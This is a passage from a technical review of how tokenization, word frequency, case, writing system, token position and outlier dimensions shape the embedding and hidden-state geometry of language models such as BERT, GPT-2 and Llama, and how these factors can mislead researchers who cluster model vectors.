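Tokenizers mostly split rare words, so a difference between whole and split words may be due to frequency. The same problem made the identity probe's low error rate on rare words hard to interpret. Garí Soler and colleagues collected pairs of words in which BERT's tokenizer splits neither word, one word or both. Among nouns with a single dictionary sense, words in the unsplit pairs were typically about 160 times as frequent as words in the pairs where both were split. In a smaller set restricted to a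 narrow frequency range, they were still about 4 times as frequent.

A rare word can be made up of very common pieces, so controlling for token frequency is not the same as controlling for word frequency.

In multilingual data, subword status also correlates with language. Multilingual BERT splits 14 percent of English words, 67 percent of Finnish and 76 percent of Korean (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021, *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*).

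### Regions in BERT's embedding table

In *PromptBERT*, Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) plotted the input embeddings of three models in two dimensions. In RoBERTa and the cased version of BERT, the tokens fell roughly into three regions: lower-case tokens that begin a word, capitalized tokens that begin a word, and continuation pieces. Uncased BERT, which converts all text to lower case, formed only two regions. Frequent tokens were also close together, while rare ones were scattered. This frequency pattern was stronger among tokens that begin a word in BERT and among continuation pieces in RoBERTa.

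Spelling form can divide an embedding table into these regions even without anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in similar directions. The regions appeared in RoBERTa, where the average cosine between two tokens was 0.02, as well as in cased BERT (0.15) and uncased BERT (0.44). Jiang and colleagues conclude that such biases are unrelated to anisotropy, but three models are too few to establish that.

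Jiang and colleagues tested whether the biases do harm by representing each sentence as the average of its input embeddings and removing one more group of tokens from the average at each step. The scores below are rank correlations with human ratings of sentence similarity, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven datasets.

| Tokens removed | BERT cased | BERT uncased | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
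| None | 56.93 | 56.02 | 55.88 |
| 36 most frequent | 60.27 | 59.65 | 65.41 |
| Also continuation pieces | 64.83 | 62.20 | 64.89 |
| Also capitalized tokens | 65.07 | – | 65.06 |
| Also punctuation | 66.05 | 63.10 | 67.64 |

Correcting the geometry accounts for only part of the large total gains of 7 to 12 points. The frequent tokens include *the*, *of* and *is*, which carry little information about a sentence's topic wherever their embeddings lie, so leaving them out would improve most averages of word vectors. The list also contains *dog*, *woman* and *playing*, which suggests that the counts come from the test sentences and not from the models' training text. The step for capitals changed only one of the seven datasets, so its small effect on the average is little evidence of how much case matters.

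Removing continuation pieces tests subword status more directly. It raised the scores of the two BERT models by 4.6 and 2.6 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 0.5, possibly because RoBERTa's tokenizer marks the beginning of a word by the space before it. The first word of a sentence has no such space, so if Jiang and colleagues removed every token without one, they also removed the opening words of sentences.

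Another experiment compared two BERT-like models that differed only in weight tying. The tied model's shared table and the untied model's output table both showed strong frequency, subword and case biases. These biases were much weaker in the untied input table, whose sentence averages scored 49.4, compared with 45.7 for the tied table and 43.3 for the untied output table. This suggests that next-token or masked-token prediction is the main reason embeddings cluster by frequency, subword status and case. Such clustering is plausibly useful in the output embeddings, since every whole word is a wrong answer where the text needs the rest of a word.

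### How averaging pieces creates groups

Researchers who study words instead of tokens need one vector per word, which they usually get by averaging the vectors of the word's pieces. Averaging can make words group by their number of pieces even if the piece vectors contain no such grouping.

Write each piece's vector as μ + d, where μ is the mean of all piece vectors and d is the piece's deviation from it. A word with *k* pieces then has the vector

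μ + (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

Suppose the deviations are independent and have an average squared length of s². Their dot products with each other average zero, so the sum has an average squared length of ks². Dividing the sum by *k* divides its squared length by k², which leaves s²/k. The typical distance of the word from μ is therefore

s / √k

With s = 10 and a mean vector of length 5, unrelated words with the same number of pieces compare as follows:

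| Pieces per word | Distance from the mean | Distance between two words | Cosine between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 0.50 |

A one-piece word is also closer to an unrelated four-piece word (a distance of 11.2) than to an unrelated one-piece word. Words with many pieces therefore form a dense core around the mean and appear as neighbours of unrelated words.

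Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found this artefact in BERT. When they plotted the lengths and variances of averaged word vectors, words with the same number of pieces formed visible clusters, especially in the lower layers. Both length and variance fell as the number of pieces rose. They suggest that averaging pulls the coordinates toward zero, though strictly it pulls them toward the overall mean, which is usually not zero. They used tokens in their main analysis to avoid the problem.

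The artefact faded in deeper layers, probably because attention mixes information between the pieces of a word, so their deviations are no longer independent. If the deviations have lengths close to s and an average cosine of ρ, the squared distance from the mean becomes s²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, a four-piece word in the example is 7.9 from the mean instead of 5, much closer to the 10 of a one-piece word.

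Averaging input embeddings also makes words that share a piece look similar. Two words of two pieces each, with one piece in common, have a cosine of about 0.5 after centering, whatever they mean. Haslett and Cai rejected averaging because it would have made their comparison of words with shared tokens circular. They add that GPT tokenizers split *lapin*, the French word for rabbit, into *lap* and *in*, whose average would mostly reflect the meaning of the English word *lap*.

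Garí Soler and colleagues found that cosines between two split words were clearly higher than cosines between two whole words, although reference similarities from the dictionary database WordNet did not differ. Given the table above, averaging the vectors of word pieces should produce such a gap. But the gap also appeared in CharacterBERT, which builds one vector per word from its letters and so has no pieces to average. Something else about split words must contribute, and their lower frequency is an obvious candidate. Whatever the cause, a fixed cosine cutoff would link too many split words to each other.

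### First piece, last piece or mean

Using a single piece avoids the shrinkage but loses part of the word. Ács and colleagues trained small classifiers to recognize grammatical properties from the sixth layer of multilingual BERT and XLM-R, another multilingual model. Finnish nouns mark case in their endings, and with multilingual BERT, the classifiers identified it with 33.0 percent accuracy from the first piece and 90.7 percent from the last. The last piece was better in every grammatical task except Arabic noun case, where the first piece led by about 3 points. The gap was larger in lower layers, before attention had spread information between the pieces. The choice of piece made little difference for recognizing names.

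The first piece can be the same for nearly all words. XLM-R's tokenizer places a start symbol before each word, and this symbol often becomes a separate token. When Ács and colleagues tokenized words one at a time, this happened for 87 percent of Chinese words and 93 percent of Japanese ones. All these words would have the same first-piece vector in the embedding table.

In models that generate text left to right, a token's hidden state cannot depend on later tokens. GPT-4 splits *misgovern* into *mis*, *g* and *overn*. After the same preceding text, *mis* has the same hidden state in every word that begins with that token. Of the three pieces, only *overn* can have a hidden state that reflects the whole word.

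Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces represents its meaning better than using a single piece. When Garí Soler and colleagues compared BERT's cosines with reference similarities for pairs of split, single-sense nouns, the rank correlation was 0.43 with the mean and 0.26 with the longest piece. *Impact of Subword Pooling Strategy on Cross-lingual Event Detection* (2023) criticises the mean for giving every piece equal weight and proposes learned weights instead. Weighting pieces by length, a simpler alternative, did not improve on the mean in the noun comparison, with a correlation of 0.40. Learned weights depend on the task. In the grammatical tasks of Ács and colleagues, they favoured the last piece more than 80 percent of the time, which would be a poor choice for a word whose meaning lies mostly in its stem.

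### How splitting changes meaning

The detokenization hypothesis, which *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reviews, holds that early layers combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. For example, earlier researchers found neurons that respond to *Libertarian*, which the tokenizer had split into *Libert* and *arian*. If a model fully reassembled split words, the split would matter only in its lowest layers. But such neurons can exist even if the pieces still influence the combined representation.

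Haslett tested that influence in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 with Chinese characters. Many characters contain a semantic radical, a component that hints at meaning, such as the one for *horse* in the character for *camel*. The standard byte codes order characters by radical, so characters with the same first token often, but not always, share a radical. In GPT-4, about 70 percent of such pairs do, compared with 2 percent of random pairs. In GPT-4o, however, *camel* also shares its first token with *tailbone*, which has the radical for *bone*.

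Haslett asked the models to rate how similar two characters were in meaning, from 1 to 5. A shared first token raised the rating by 0.59 points in GPT-4, 0.26 in GPT-4o and 0.74 in Llama 3.1. These estimates control for whether the characters share a radical and for how similar their vectors are in FastText, a separate model that does not split characters. In another test, the models picked the odd one out of five characters. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were less likely to pick a character that shared only its first token with the others than one that shared only its radical, so the token influenced their choices more even though the radical is the real clue to meaning.

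The effect is smaller in European languages. Haslett gave the models groups of words such as *fermenting*, *professing*, *captioning* and *enveloping*, in which *ing* is a separate token, and added *whimpering*, which ends in the token *pering*. Across 12 languages, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the unusual token 34 percent of the time and Llama 3.1 26 percent, against 20 percent by chance. The five words have the same suffix and no obvious outlier in meaning, so the token may have done little more than break a tie. Still, the way the words were split had some effect on the models' answers.

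These tests measure answers, so they don't show how far splitting moves a word's hidden state. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) tests this more directly. It takes 8,933 words that are single tokens in Llama 2-7B, splits them artificially, such as *table* into *ta* and *ble*, and compares the hidden state at the last piece with that of the intact word. Because both versions are the same word, neither meaning nor word frequency can explain a difference. The design excludes words that the tokenizer always splits, which are mostly rare.

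Garí Soler and colleagues found that BERT's similarity estimates were moderately less accurate for words it splits. In their frequency-restricted set of single-sense nouns, the estimates' correlation with the reference similarities was 0.52 for pairs of whole words and 0.44 for pairs of split words. Nouns with several senses showed no such drop. Estimates for split words also improved more from layer to layer, which would make sense if the pieces need context to become unambiguous. The best layer therefore differs between whole and split words, so clustering both at one layer puts one group at a disadvantage.

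A shared piece can also indicate related meaning. Haslett and Cai compared words in 41 languages, measuring similarity with word vectors that don't depend on GPT's tokens. In Tagalog, the average cosine was 0.135 for random pairs, 0.178 for pairs that shared a string as long as a token, and 0.201 for pairs that shared an actual GPT-4 token. Averages across all the languages followed the same order, even for pairs with no root or affix in common. A cluster of words with the same piece may therefore reflect both spelling and meaning, and removing all information about pieces would also remove some information about meaning.

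### Writing systems in XLM-R and mT5

Script can largely determine which tokens are neighbours in a multilingual embedding table, or barely affect it. In *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023) compared the input embeddings of XLM-R and mT5, using versions with about 3.5 billion parameters each. They sorted tokens by writing system, with separate categories for numbers, punctuation and symbols, and trained linear classifiers to recognize each category.

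| | XLM-R | mT5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the classifiers | 99.2% | 93.3% |
| Average number of categories among a token's 50 nearest neighbours | 1.64 | 7.61 |

In XLM-R, the neighbours of *Nike* include *Adidas*, *Sony* and *BMW*. In mT5, they include *Adidas* and *Reebok*, but also *Nike* in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script. Clustering XLM-R's embeddings would mostly group tokens by writing system, while many clusters of mT5's embeddings would contain translations.

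Script is easy to decode from both embedding tables, but it dominates the distances only in XLM-R. This difference would not be visible from the accuracies alone. The categories are also coarser than languages. English, Swedish and Malay all count as Latin, so 1.64 categories can still include several languages.

Wen-Yi and Mimno did not identify the cause, and the two models differ in architecture, training method and data. Weight tying is one possible cause, since XLM-R uses the same embedding table for input and output, while mT5 uses separate ones. When a model has to fill a gap in a Thai sentence, nearly all tokens in other scripts are wrong, so separating scripts in the output embeddings helps prediction. With tied weights, the input embeddings would have the same separation, as seemed to happen with the case and subword regions in the models that Jiang and colleagues trained. Testing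 this would require two multilingual models that differ only in tying.

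## Position in hidden states

A token's frequency and subword status are fixed, but its position changes with each occurrence. Position therefore affects hidden states rather than the token embedding table, and can separate two occurrences of a word with the same meaning. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the direction along which hidden states vary most is almost entirely positional. In models that add no position vectors, the effect is harder to measure, and some of what looks like an effect of position comes from the unusual behaviour of the first token.

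### Splitting a hidden state into four parts

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measure position by averaging. For text *c* and position *t*, they write the hidden state at a given layer as

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. The positional component pos(t) is the average hidden state at position *t* over all texts, minus μ. The context component ctx(c) is the average hidden state over all positions in text *c*, minus μ. The residual is what remains.

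Suppose one coordinate takes these values in two texts of two tokens each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Text B | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Position average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5, the positional components are −2 and 2, and the context components are −1 and 1. For the first token of text A, these add up to 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The actual value is 1, so the residual is −1. The squared deviations from the overall mean total 24, of which position accounts for 16, context for 4 and the residual for 4. When all texts have the same length, the three parts always add up to the total, so each is a share of the variance.

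Song and Zhong based most of their measurements on 6,400 texts. With that many texts, the random error in a positional component is only about 1/80 of the spread of hidden states at that position.

The token's identity ends up mostly in the residual, because both averages run over many different tokens. The context component describes the text as a whole. In GPT-2, context components of passages from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents. Song and Zhong interpret these groups as topics, though passages from one document also share an author, a format and a vocabulary.

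### The curve of positions

Song and Zhong applied the method to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They estimated that the positional components occupy only about 9 to 13 directions in a space of 768 to 4,096 dimensions. Plotted along their top two principal components, they form a smooth curve, often a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other. The curve also appeared when BLOOM processed random tokens, so the kinds of words that tend to begin a text can't explain it.

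Positional components span few directions because they vary smoothly with position. Song and Zhong prove that if the cosine between two positional components changes smoothly with both positions, a few slowly varying waves can reproduce the table of cosines. In GPT-2, the ten lowest frequencies capture over 99 percent of that table. In a small model trained only on addition problems, they capture about half, and the pattern has visible breaks. The shape therefore depends on the training data as well as the architecture.

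To judge how strongly position affects distances, Song and Zhong compared the largest direction of the positional components with the largest direction of the hidden states. Squaring their ratios turns them into percentages of variance:

| | Input | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 96% | 71% | 23% | 0.6% |
| BERT | 22% | 95% | 81% | 43% | 36% |

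Position accounts for 96 percent of the variance along the dominant direction of the hidden states in GPT-2's sixth layer. K-means with only a few clusters would therefore probably divide these states into early and late positions, whatever the texts were about. The 96 percent applies only to that direction, not to the total variance, and hundreds of other directions could together contain more variance than it does.

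In Llama 2 the corresponding figure is only about 0.5 to 4 percent, depending on the text. This could mean that position matters little, or that a few tokens with enormous values inflate the largest direction of the hidden states. Almost all the variance of Llama 2's positional components lies along a single direction after the input layer, compared with about half in GPT-2. A few early positions with unusual averages could produce this pattern.

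Song and Zhong also report that the position and context components are nearly at right angles in GPT-2 and BERT, with a cosine of about 0.05, below the roughly 0.1 they give as a random baseline. In Llama 2 the cosine was between 0.19 and 0.32, so the two are much less clearly separated.

They leave out the last layer because they found little information about position in it, and suggest that the model no longer needs position once it is about to predict a token. The table supports this for GPT-2 but not for BERT, where 36 percent remains. Even in GPT-2, the percentage may fall partly because other variation grows. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three coordinates in GPT-2's last layer have exceptionally high variance.

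### Position axes shared across languages

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, looked for position information in the hidden states of XLM-R on text in 88 languages. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups relative to the spread within each group. Each group held 8,000 hidden states from one position, drawn from all the languages, and the groups covered every sixteenth position.

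Along some of these directions, the hidden states followed a curve from the beginning of the text to the end, so each point on the curve corresponded to an absolute position. Along others they went around a ring, so positions a fixed distance apart fell at the same point. Spirals combined the two shapes. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model needs both kinds of information, since a ring makes nearby tokens easy to compare and a curve locates a token in the whole text.

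The languages overlapped along these axes, so a reader could tell a token's position from the plots without knowing its language. Chang and colleagues say this is expected, because XLM-R adds the same position vectors to text in every language. The axes also stayed nearly the same from the second layer to the last, which is more informative.

Discriminant analysis alone shows only that position is decodable, but Chang and colleagues also found the spirals along the directions of greatest variance in the middle layers, so position is dominant in XLM-R as well. Someone who clusters multilingual hidden states could therefore mistake a stretch of the position curve for a concept that the languages share, because the cluster would contain tokens from dozens of languages.

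### Position without position vectors

BLOOM reduces attention to distant tokens, and Llama 2 uses rotary encoding. Neither model adds position vectors to the input, where the positional component is almost absent. The component appears once attention has run. For BLOOM on web text, the percentage defined above is 0.01 at the input, 1.9 at the next layer measured, and about 12 at its first peak.

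Attention can create position information because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Suppose every text begins with the same start marker, and a head attends equally to all the tokens it can. If the marker contributes 1 to some coordinate and every other token contributes 0, the head's output in that coordinate is 1/t at position *t*. The output is 0.5 at position 2 and 0.33 at position 3, but 0.0100 at position 100 and 0.0099 at position 101. A later layer could easily tell the first few positions apart, but distant ones would be hard to distinguish using this signal alone.

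Rotary encoding affects attention only through the distances between tokens, so a text with nothing in front of it has the same hidden states at positions 1,001–1,100 as at positions 1–100. In a rotary decoder, a token's "position" is therefore the amount of text before it.

An encoder such as BERT has no causal mask, so it can't count this way. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer encoders with different position methods and fitted linear probes to predict each token's place in a 512-token text. With rotary encoding, the probes explained 6 to 32 percent of the variation in position, depending on the layer. With learned position vectors, they explained 99 percent in the first layer and 82 percent in the fifth. Clusters are therefore less likely to follow absolute position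 in a rotary encoder than in one with learned position vectors, at least in small models like these.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses random text to estimate positional components in decoders with rotary position embeddings. Wang gave three Pythia models 32 sequences, each with a start marker and 127 random tokens, and averaged the middle layer's hidden states at each position. Deleting the two main directions of these averages from every layer raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.2 to 9.3 nats. In three GPT-2 models, deleting the two main directions of the learned position vectors raised the loss by at most 0.4 nats.

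The GPT-2 directions come from vectors that the model adds at the input, while the Pythia directions come from hidden states halfway through the model, so the comparison does not show that position matters more in Pythia. Wang's procedure also appears to keep the start marker, which Song and Zhong would have dropped. If the marker's hidden state is very different from all the others, the main "positional" direction may mostly separate the marker from the rest of the text.

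### Growing differences in a rotary model

In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of rotary encoding build up over layers. They used Llama-4 Scout, which alternates rotary layers with layers that have no position encoding, and filled its context with 64 copies of the same 2,048 tokens. They then compared the hidden state of the last token before the end marker across copies. Because the copies are identical, they attributed any difference to position.

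The queries in the first layer were identical until rotation made them differ. The hidden states then moved further apart with each layer. Their similarity to the first copy did not fall steadily with distance. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the overlap of many rotation speeds. The order of the most likely next tokens varied somewhat between copies, but the ten most likely tokens stayed largely the same.

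These results are puzzling if, as Huber and colleagues write, the copies do not attend to one another. Each copy would then in effect be the same text at a different position, with nothing before it, so rotary encoding alone should give the copies the same hidden states at every layer.

Something else must therefore have contributed. The copies may have attended to one another, which would give later copies more text to draw on. Rounding errors at large rotation angles could also grow from layer to layer, as could the effect of any other component that depends on absolute position. The experiment used one model and one repeated passage, and Huber and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. The experiment still shows that identical passages can have different hidden states in a current rotary model, which matters for clustering even if the cause is uncertain.

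### Position written again in later layers

The position vectors that GPT-2 adds at the input stay the same size unless a later block cancels them. But Song and Zhong found that the average hidden state became about 11 times longer in the first block and about 110 times longer by the last layer. The positional components also grew steeply. After the first block, hidden states were nearly at right angles to the input.

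The original position vectors are therefore too small to account for most of the positional component in the middle layers. Attention heads or feedforward networks must add position information again, in new directions and at a larger scale. Subtracting GPT-2's position vectors from its middle-layer hidden states would leave most of the position information in place.

Wang's study of the weights fits this account. It compared the directions in which each part of the model writes with those each attention head reads. In GPT-2, the heads of the second and third blocks read the position vectors more strongly than chance would predict, while almost all other heads read little from them. Later heads that depend on position must get it from what earlier blocks wrote. But the weights only show which connections are possible, and neither study identifies the heads that write this second position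 code.

The curve of positions helps some attention heads favour nearby tokens. Song and Zhong split the attention scores in GPT-2 into a part that depends only on positional components and parts that involve the rest of the hidden state. In the heads they examined, attention to neighbouring tokens came mainly from the positional part, while attention to an earlier copy of the same token came from the non-positional part. In more than 43 percent of GPT-2's heads, the positional part was highest at the current token for over 80 percent of positions. Because the curve is smooth, nearby tokens also score highly in these heads.

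### The first token

Song and Zhong drop the first token of every text because it receives a large share of attention and distorts the plots. In a model with a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state depends only on which token it is. Even the choice of token seems to matter little. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions.

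They found the same in RoBERTa, where the cosine for the other positions was 0.56. The GPT-2 result is more informative, because RoBERTa's inputs normally begin with the same start marker. If the test sequences included that marker, a cosine near 1 at the first position would be unsurprising.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) reviews evidence that models put this excess attention on a few uninformative positions, called attention sinks, usually the first position. It also covers massive activations, which are very large values that hardly depend on context and act like a constant built into the model. Some studies connect massive activations to attention sinks, since a token with an extreme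 hidden state is easy for a head to select when the head has nothing to add.

A single unusual position can change a clustering result more than its small share of the data suggests. Suppose all texts have 512 tokens, and the first tokens lie 50 times as far from the mean of the others as the others typically do. If the average squared distance of the other tokens from their mean is 1, giving the first tokens their own cluster reduces the average error by about

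(1/512) × (511/512) × 50² ≈ 4.9

Dividing the other tokens can reduce the error by at most 1, so k-means would separate the first tokens before anything else. If the first tokens were only 5 times as far away, separating them would reduce the error by about 0.05, and a division by topic could easily come first.

A cluster of tokens from the start of each text could be hard to recognise. If each text is a whole article, the cluster might contain *The*, *In* and *However*, which look like a category of opening words. If the researcher cut the texts at arbitrary points, it would contain a random mixture. The researcher could see the cause immediately from each token's position, but lists of cluster members often omit it.

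### How a few coordinates decide a cosine

An outlier dimension is a coordinate with values far larger than the rest. Suppose two hidden states each have 768 coordinates, of which 767 are independent and typically of size 1, and the last is 40 in both. The expected dot product is 1,600, all of it from the last coordinate, and each squared length is about 2,367, so the cosine is about 0.68.

Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect on random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They calculated how much of the average cosine came from the single largest contributor, then removed that coordinate and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original cosines:

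| | Average cosine | Share from one coordinate | Variation still predicted without it | Without the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% | 12% | 15% |

The second and third columns measure different things. A coordinate with the same large value in every hidden state raises all cosines without changing which pairs are more similar than others, and it doesn't affect k-means because it shifts every point equally. A coordinate that varies a lot between tokens affects both cosines and distances. In BERT's layer 11, nearly all the variation in cosine depended on one of the 768 coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, so switching from cosine similarity to k-means doesn't avoid the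 problem.

This also changes how to interpret anisotropy in these models, because a few coordinates can produce a high average cosine even when not all directions are uneven. With the top five coordinates removed, the average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model tested.

### Whether outlier dimensions encode position or frequency

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) traced the outliers to position. Coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6 percent of BERT's hidden states, and coordinate 588 always had the highest value in RoBERTa's. The same coordinates stood out in the learned position vectors, though in BERT only in the vector for the first position. Probes trained to predict position also relied more on these coordinates than on others.

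The evidence from BERT is ambiguous because its first position always holds the same special token. An outlier in that position vector could help the model recognise that token rather than count positions. The probes show that the coordinates help predict position, but they can't show why the outliers arose.

Luo and colleagues trained RoBERTa twice, once with position vectors and once without. One coordinate held the highest value in 82.6 percent of hidden states in the model with position vectors, and no such outlier appeared in the other model. This is the strongest evidence that position vectors cause the outlier, because the researchers removed the suspected cause themselves.

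However, removing the position vectors also made the model much worse at predicting tokens, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3 for the normal version. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it can't use word order without some position encoding, and the two models therefore differ in almost everything they learned. Outliers may require position vectors, or only a model that has learned to process sentences. A fairer comparison would replace the position vectors with another working method of encoding position.

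Later models allow something close to that comparison. In six models, Wang compared the plane of the two coordinates with the largest typical values to the plane of the top two principal components. In five of them, the two planes contained almost identical directions, with a cosine of at least 0.93. Three of the six are Pythia models, which have no position vectors, so at least two of the five are Pythia models. A few coordinates can therefore dominate the hidden states without position vectors, though position could still be involved through the first token.

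Puccetti and colleagues (2022) connected the outliers in BERT and RoBERTa to token frequency instead, because the size of the outlier values correlated with how often a token occurred. Given this correlation, clusters based on the outliers will partly follow frequency. But frequency may not have produced the outliers, since frequent tokens also differ from rare ones in grammar and typical position. Testing whether it did would require changing token frequencies in the training text while keeping everything else the same.

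The explanations based on frequency and position are compatible. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier coordinates responded especially to the full stop, to the first position, or to both. Because the full stop is one of the most frequent tokens, a coordinate that singles it out will correlate with frequency, while one that singles out the first token will correlate with position.

Different coordinates may also have different roles. Wang lists coordinates 447 and 138 as GPT-2's two largest outliers. In GPT-2's embedding table, coordinate 138 tends to be higher for common tokens, but it has only small values in the position vectors. At least one of GPT-2's outliers therefore seems more closely related to frequency than to position. The term "outlier dimension" describes the size of a coordinate's values, so these coordinates need not all have the same cause.

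The evidence also conflicts on whether these coordinates matter for a model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in GPT-2's final layer and found that its predictions barely changed. Wang deleted GPT-2's two largest coordinates from the input of every layer, and the loss rose by 4.2 nats. The results probably differ because Wang's deletion also affected earlier layers, where a coordinate can be essential for attention even if it has little use once only the final prediction remains.

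Zeroing the outliers helped only slightly in telling word senses apart. When Luo and colleagues tried it on the WiC sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 68.4 percent for BERT and from 69.0 to 69.9 percent for RoBERTa, although both models' embedding spaces became nearly isotropic.

### Clusters that recover an injected position

Position can also be what a researcher wants to find. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can report a change to their own hidden states. They gave Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B a prompt with ten labelled tokens. In some trials, they added a concept vector, a direction associated with a concept, to the hidden state of one of the tokens. The model had to identify the affected token or answer that nothing had changed.

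The models named the right token in 44 to 66 percent of the altered trials, averaged over six sets of labels, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten. Zou and colleagues had selected the concepts each model located best, so these figures are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts.

To find where the answer arises, they ran k-means on the hidden state of the prompt's last token at each layer. They matched the clusters to the ten injection positions using one set of trials, then tested the same matching on another. In every model, accuracy jumped from one layer to the next, at layer 24 in Qwen, layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Gemma. In plots, the ten groups largely overlapped one layer before the jump and were distinct at the jump.

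The clustered vectors all come from the last token of the prompt, so its frequency, subword status and position can't explain the clusters. The clusters follow the position of a different token, which the model has to identify to answer correctly. Subtracting the average hidden state at each position, a common correction for position effects, would not remove them.

The injected concept varied from trial to trial, but the hidden states clustered by where it was injected. Running k-means at this layer to find out which concept the model was processing would produce ten distinct clusters, each containing a mix of concepts.

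Zou and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this position information. In each model, one or two attention heads at the layer of the jump attended to the token just after the altered one. When they redirected those heads to a different candidate, that candidate became the most common answer in all three models, though the effect was weaker in Gemma. This shows that the heads carrying position information help determine the answer, whereas the clusters alone would show only that the information was present.

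### Encoders with separate position coordinates

Lequeu and colleagues built an encoder that stores position and meaning in separate coordinates, so researchers don't have to separate them after training. Each hidden state has 48 coordinates for position and 720 for everything else. Attention computes a score from each part, adds the two scores and a term for relative distance, and then updates each part separately. The parts exchange information directly only in the feedforward network. The model predicts masked words from the 720 semantic coordinates alone.

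The learned position vectors were very simple, with two principal components accounting for 94 percent of their variance, compared with 23 percent in an ordinary encoder with learned position vectors. In deeper layers, the position coordinates also began to reflect document structure. Tokens from the same sentence formed clusters that became more distinct from layer to layer. This structure did not appear when Lequeu and colleagues gave each part its own feedforward network, so the position coordinates apparently need information about content, such as punctuation and line breaks, to mark where sentences end.

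Separating the coordinates left some positional information in the semantic part. The table shows the share of variation that linear probes explained in the fifth of the six layers. The first column is for a token's place in the whole text, and the second is for its progress through its segment, usually a sentence.

| | Place in the text | Progress through the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder, learned position vectors | 82% | 66% |
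| Ordinary encoder, rotary encoding | 18% | 68% |
| Separated encoder, position coordinates | 89% | 6% |
| Separated encoder, semantic coordinates | 26% | 73% |

The semantic coordinates contain almost all the information about how far a token is through its segment. This makes sense, because grammar and punctuation indicate whether a token is near the beginning or end of a sentence. Clustering these 720 coordinates could therefore still group tokens by their position in the sentence. The rotary encoder has the same problem, even though a token's position in the whole text is hard to recover from it.

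The design also tests why position fades in the last layer. In the ordinary encoder with learned position vectors, the share that the probes explained fell from 82 percent in the fifth layer to 24 percent in the sixth, or 34 percent according to the paper's text. Lequeu and colleagues trained a second version of the separated encoder that used all 768 coordinates for prediction. Its position coordinates lost much of their information in the last layer, while those of the original version did not. This supports Song and Zhong's suggestion that models discard position when they must use the last hidden state for prediction.

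On standard language tasks, the separated encoder performed about as well as the ordinary ones. It scored best on 42 of 65 linguistic properties in a probing benchmark, but it had about 6 percent more parameters than the main comparison models. A rotary encoder with the same total width beat it on word structure but trailed it in the other four areas. All the models were small, read at most 512 tokens and had no causal mask. In a decoder, positional information from the mask could enter the semantic coordinates, so the same design might separate position from meaning less well.

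## What published clusters contain

Researchers who cluster model vectors find groups with a shared meaning, such as countries, body parts or unpleasant adjectives. They also find groups that share only a capital letter, a word piece or a place in a fixed phrase, and some studies count these as concepts too.

Four studies cover the main approaches. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* clustered RoBERTa's input embeddings to test whether the model stores word meanings before it processes any context. *Aligned at the Start* (Khatir, Kabra and Reddy, 2024) compared human categories with groups in the input embeddings of several models. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered hidden states. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) grouped tokens by how a small model responds to slight changes in its training data.

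| Study | Vectors | Clustering | Evidence of meaning | Surface variables controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* | Input embeddings of RoBERTa-base | k-means, 200 clusters | Inspection; human ratings of words | Duplicates by case and spacing, in the ratings test only |
| Khatir and colleagues | Input embeddings of ALBERT, T5 and Llama 3 | Communities in a nearest-neighbour graph, from 1 to 32,535 | Databases of names and places; order of numbers | None, apart from a check of case in T5 |
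| Dalvi and colleagues | Hidden states of BERT-base, all layers | Ward's method, 1,000 clusters per layer | Three annotators for 279 last-layer clusters; automatic labels for the rest | Frequency, by keeping only words that occurred 2 to 10 times |
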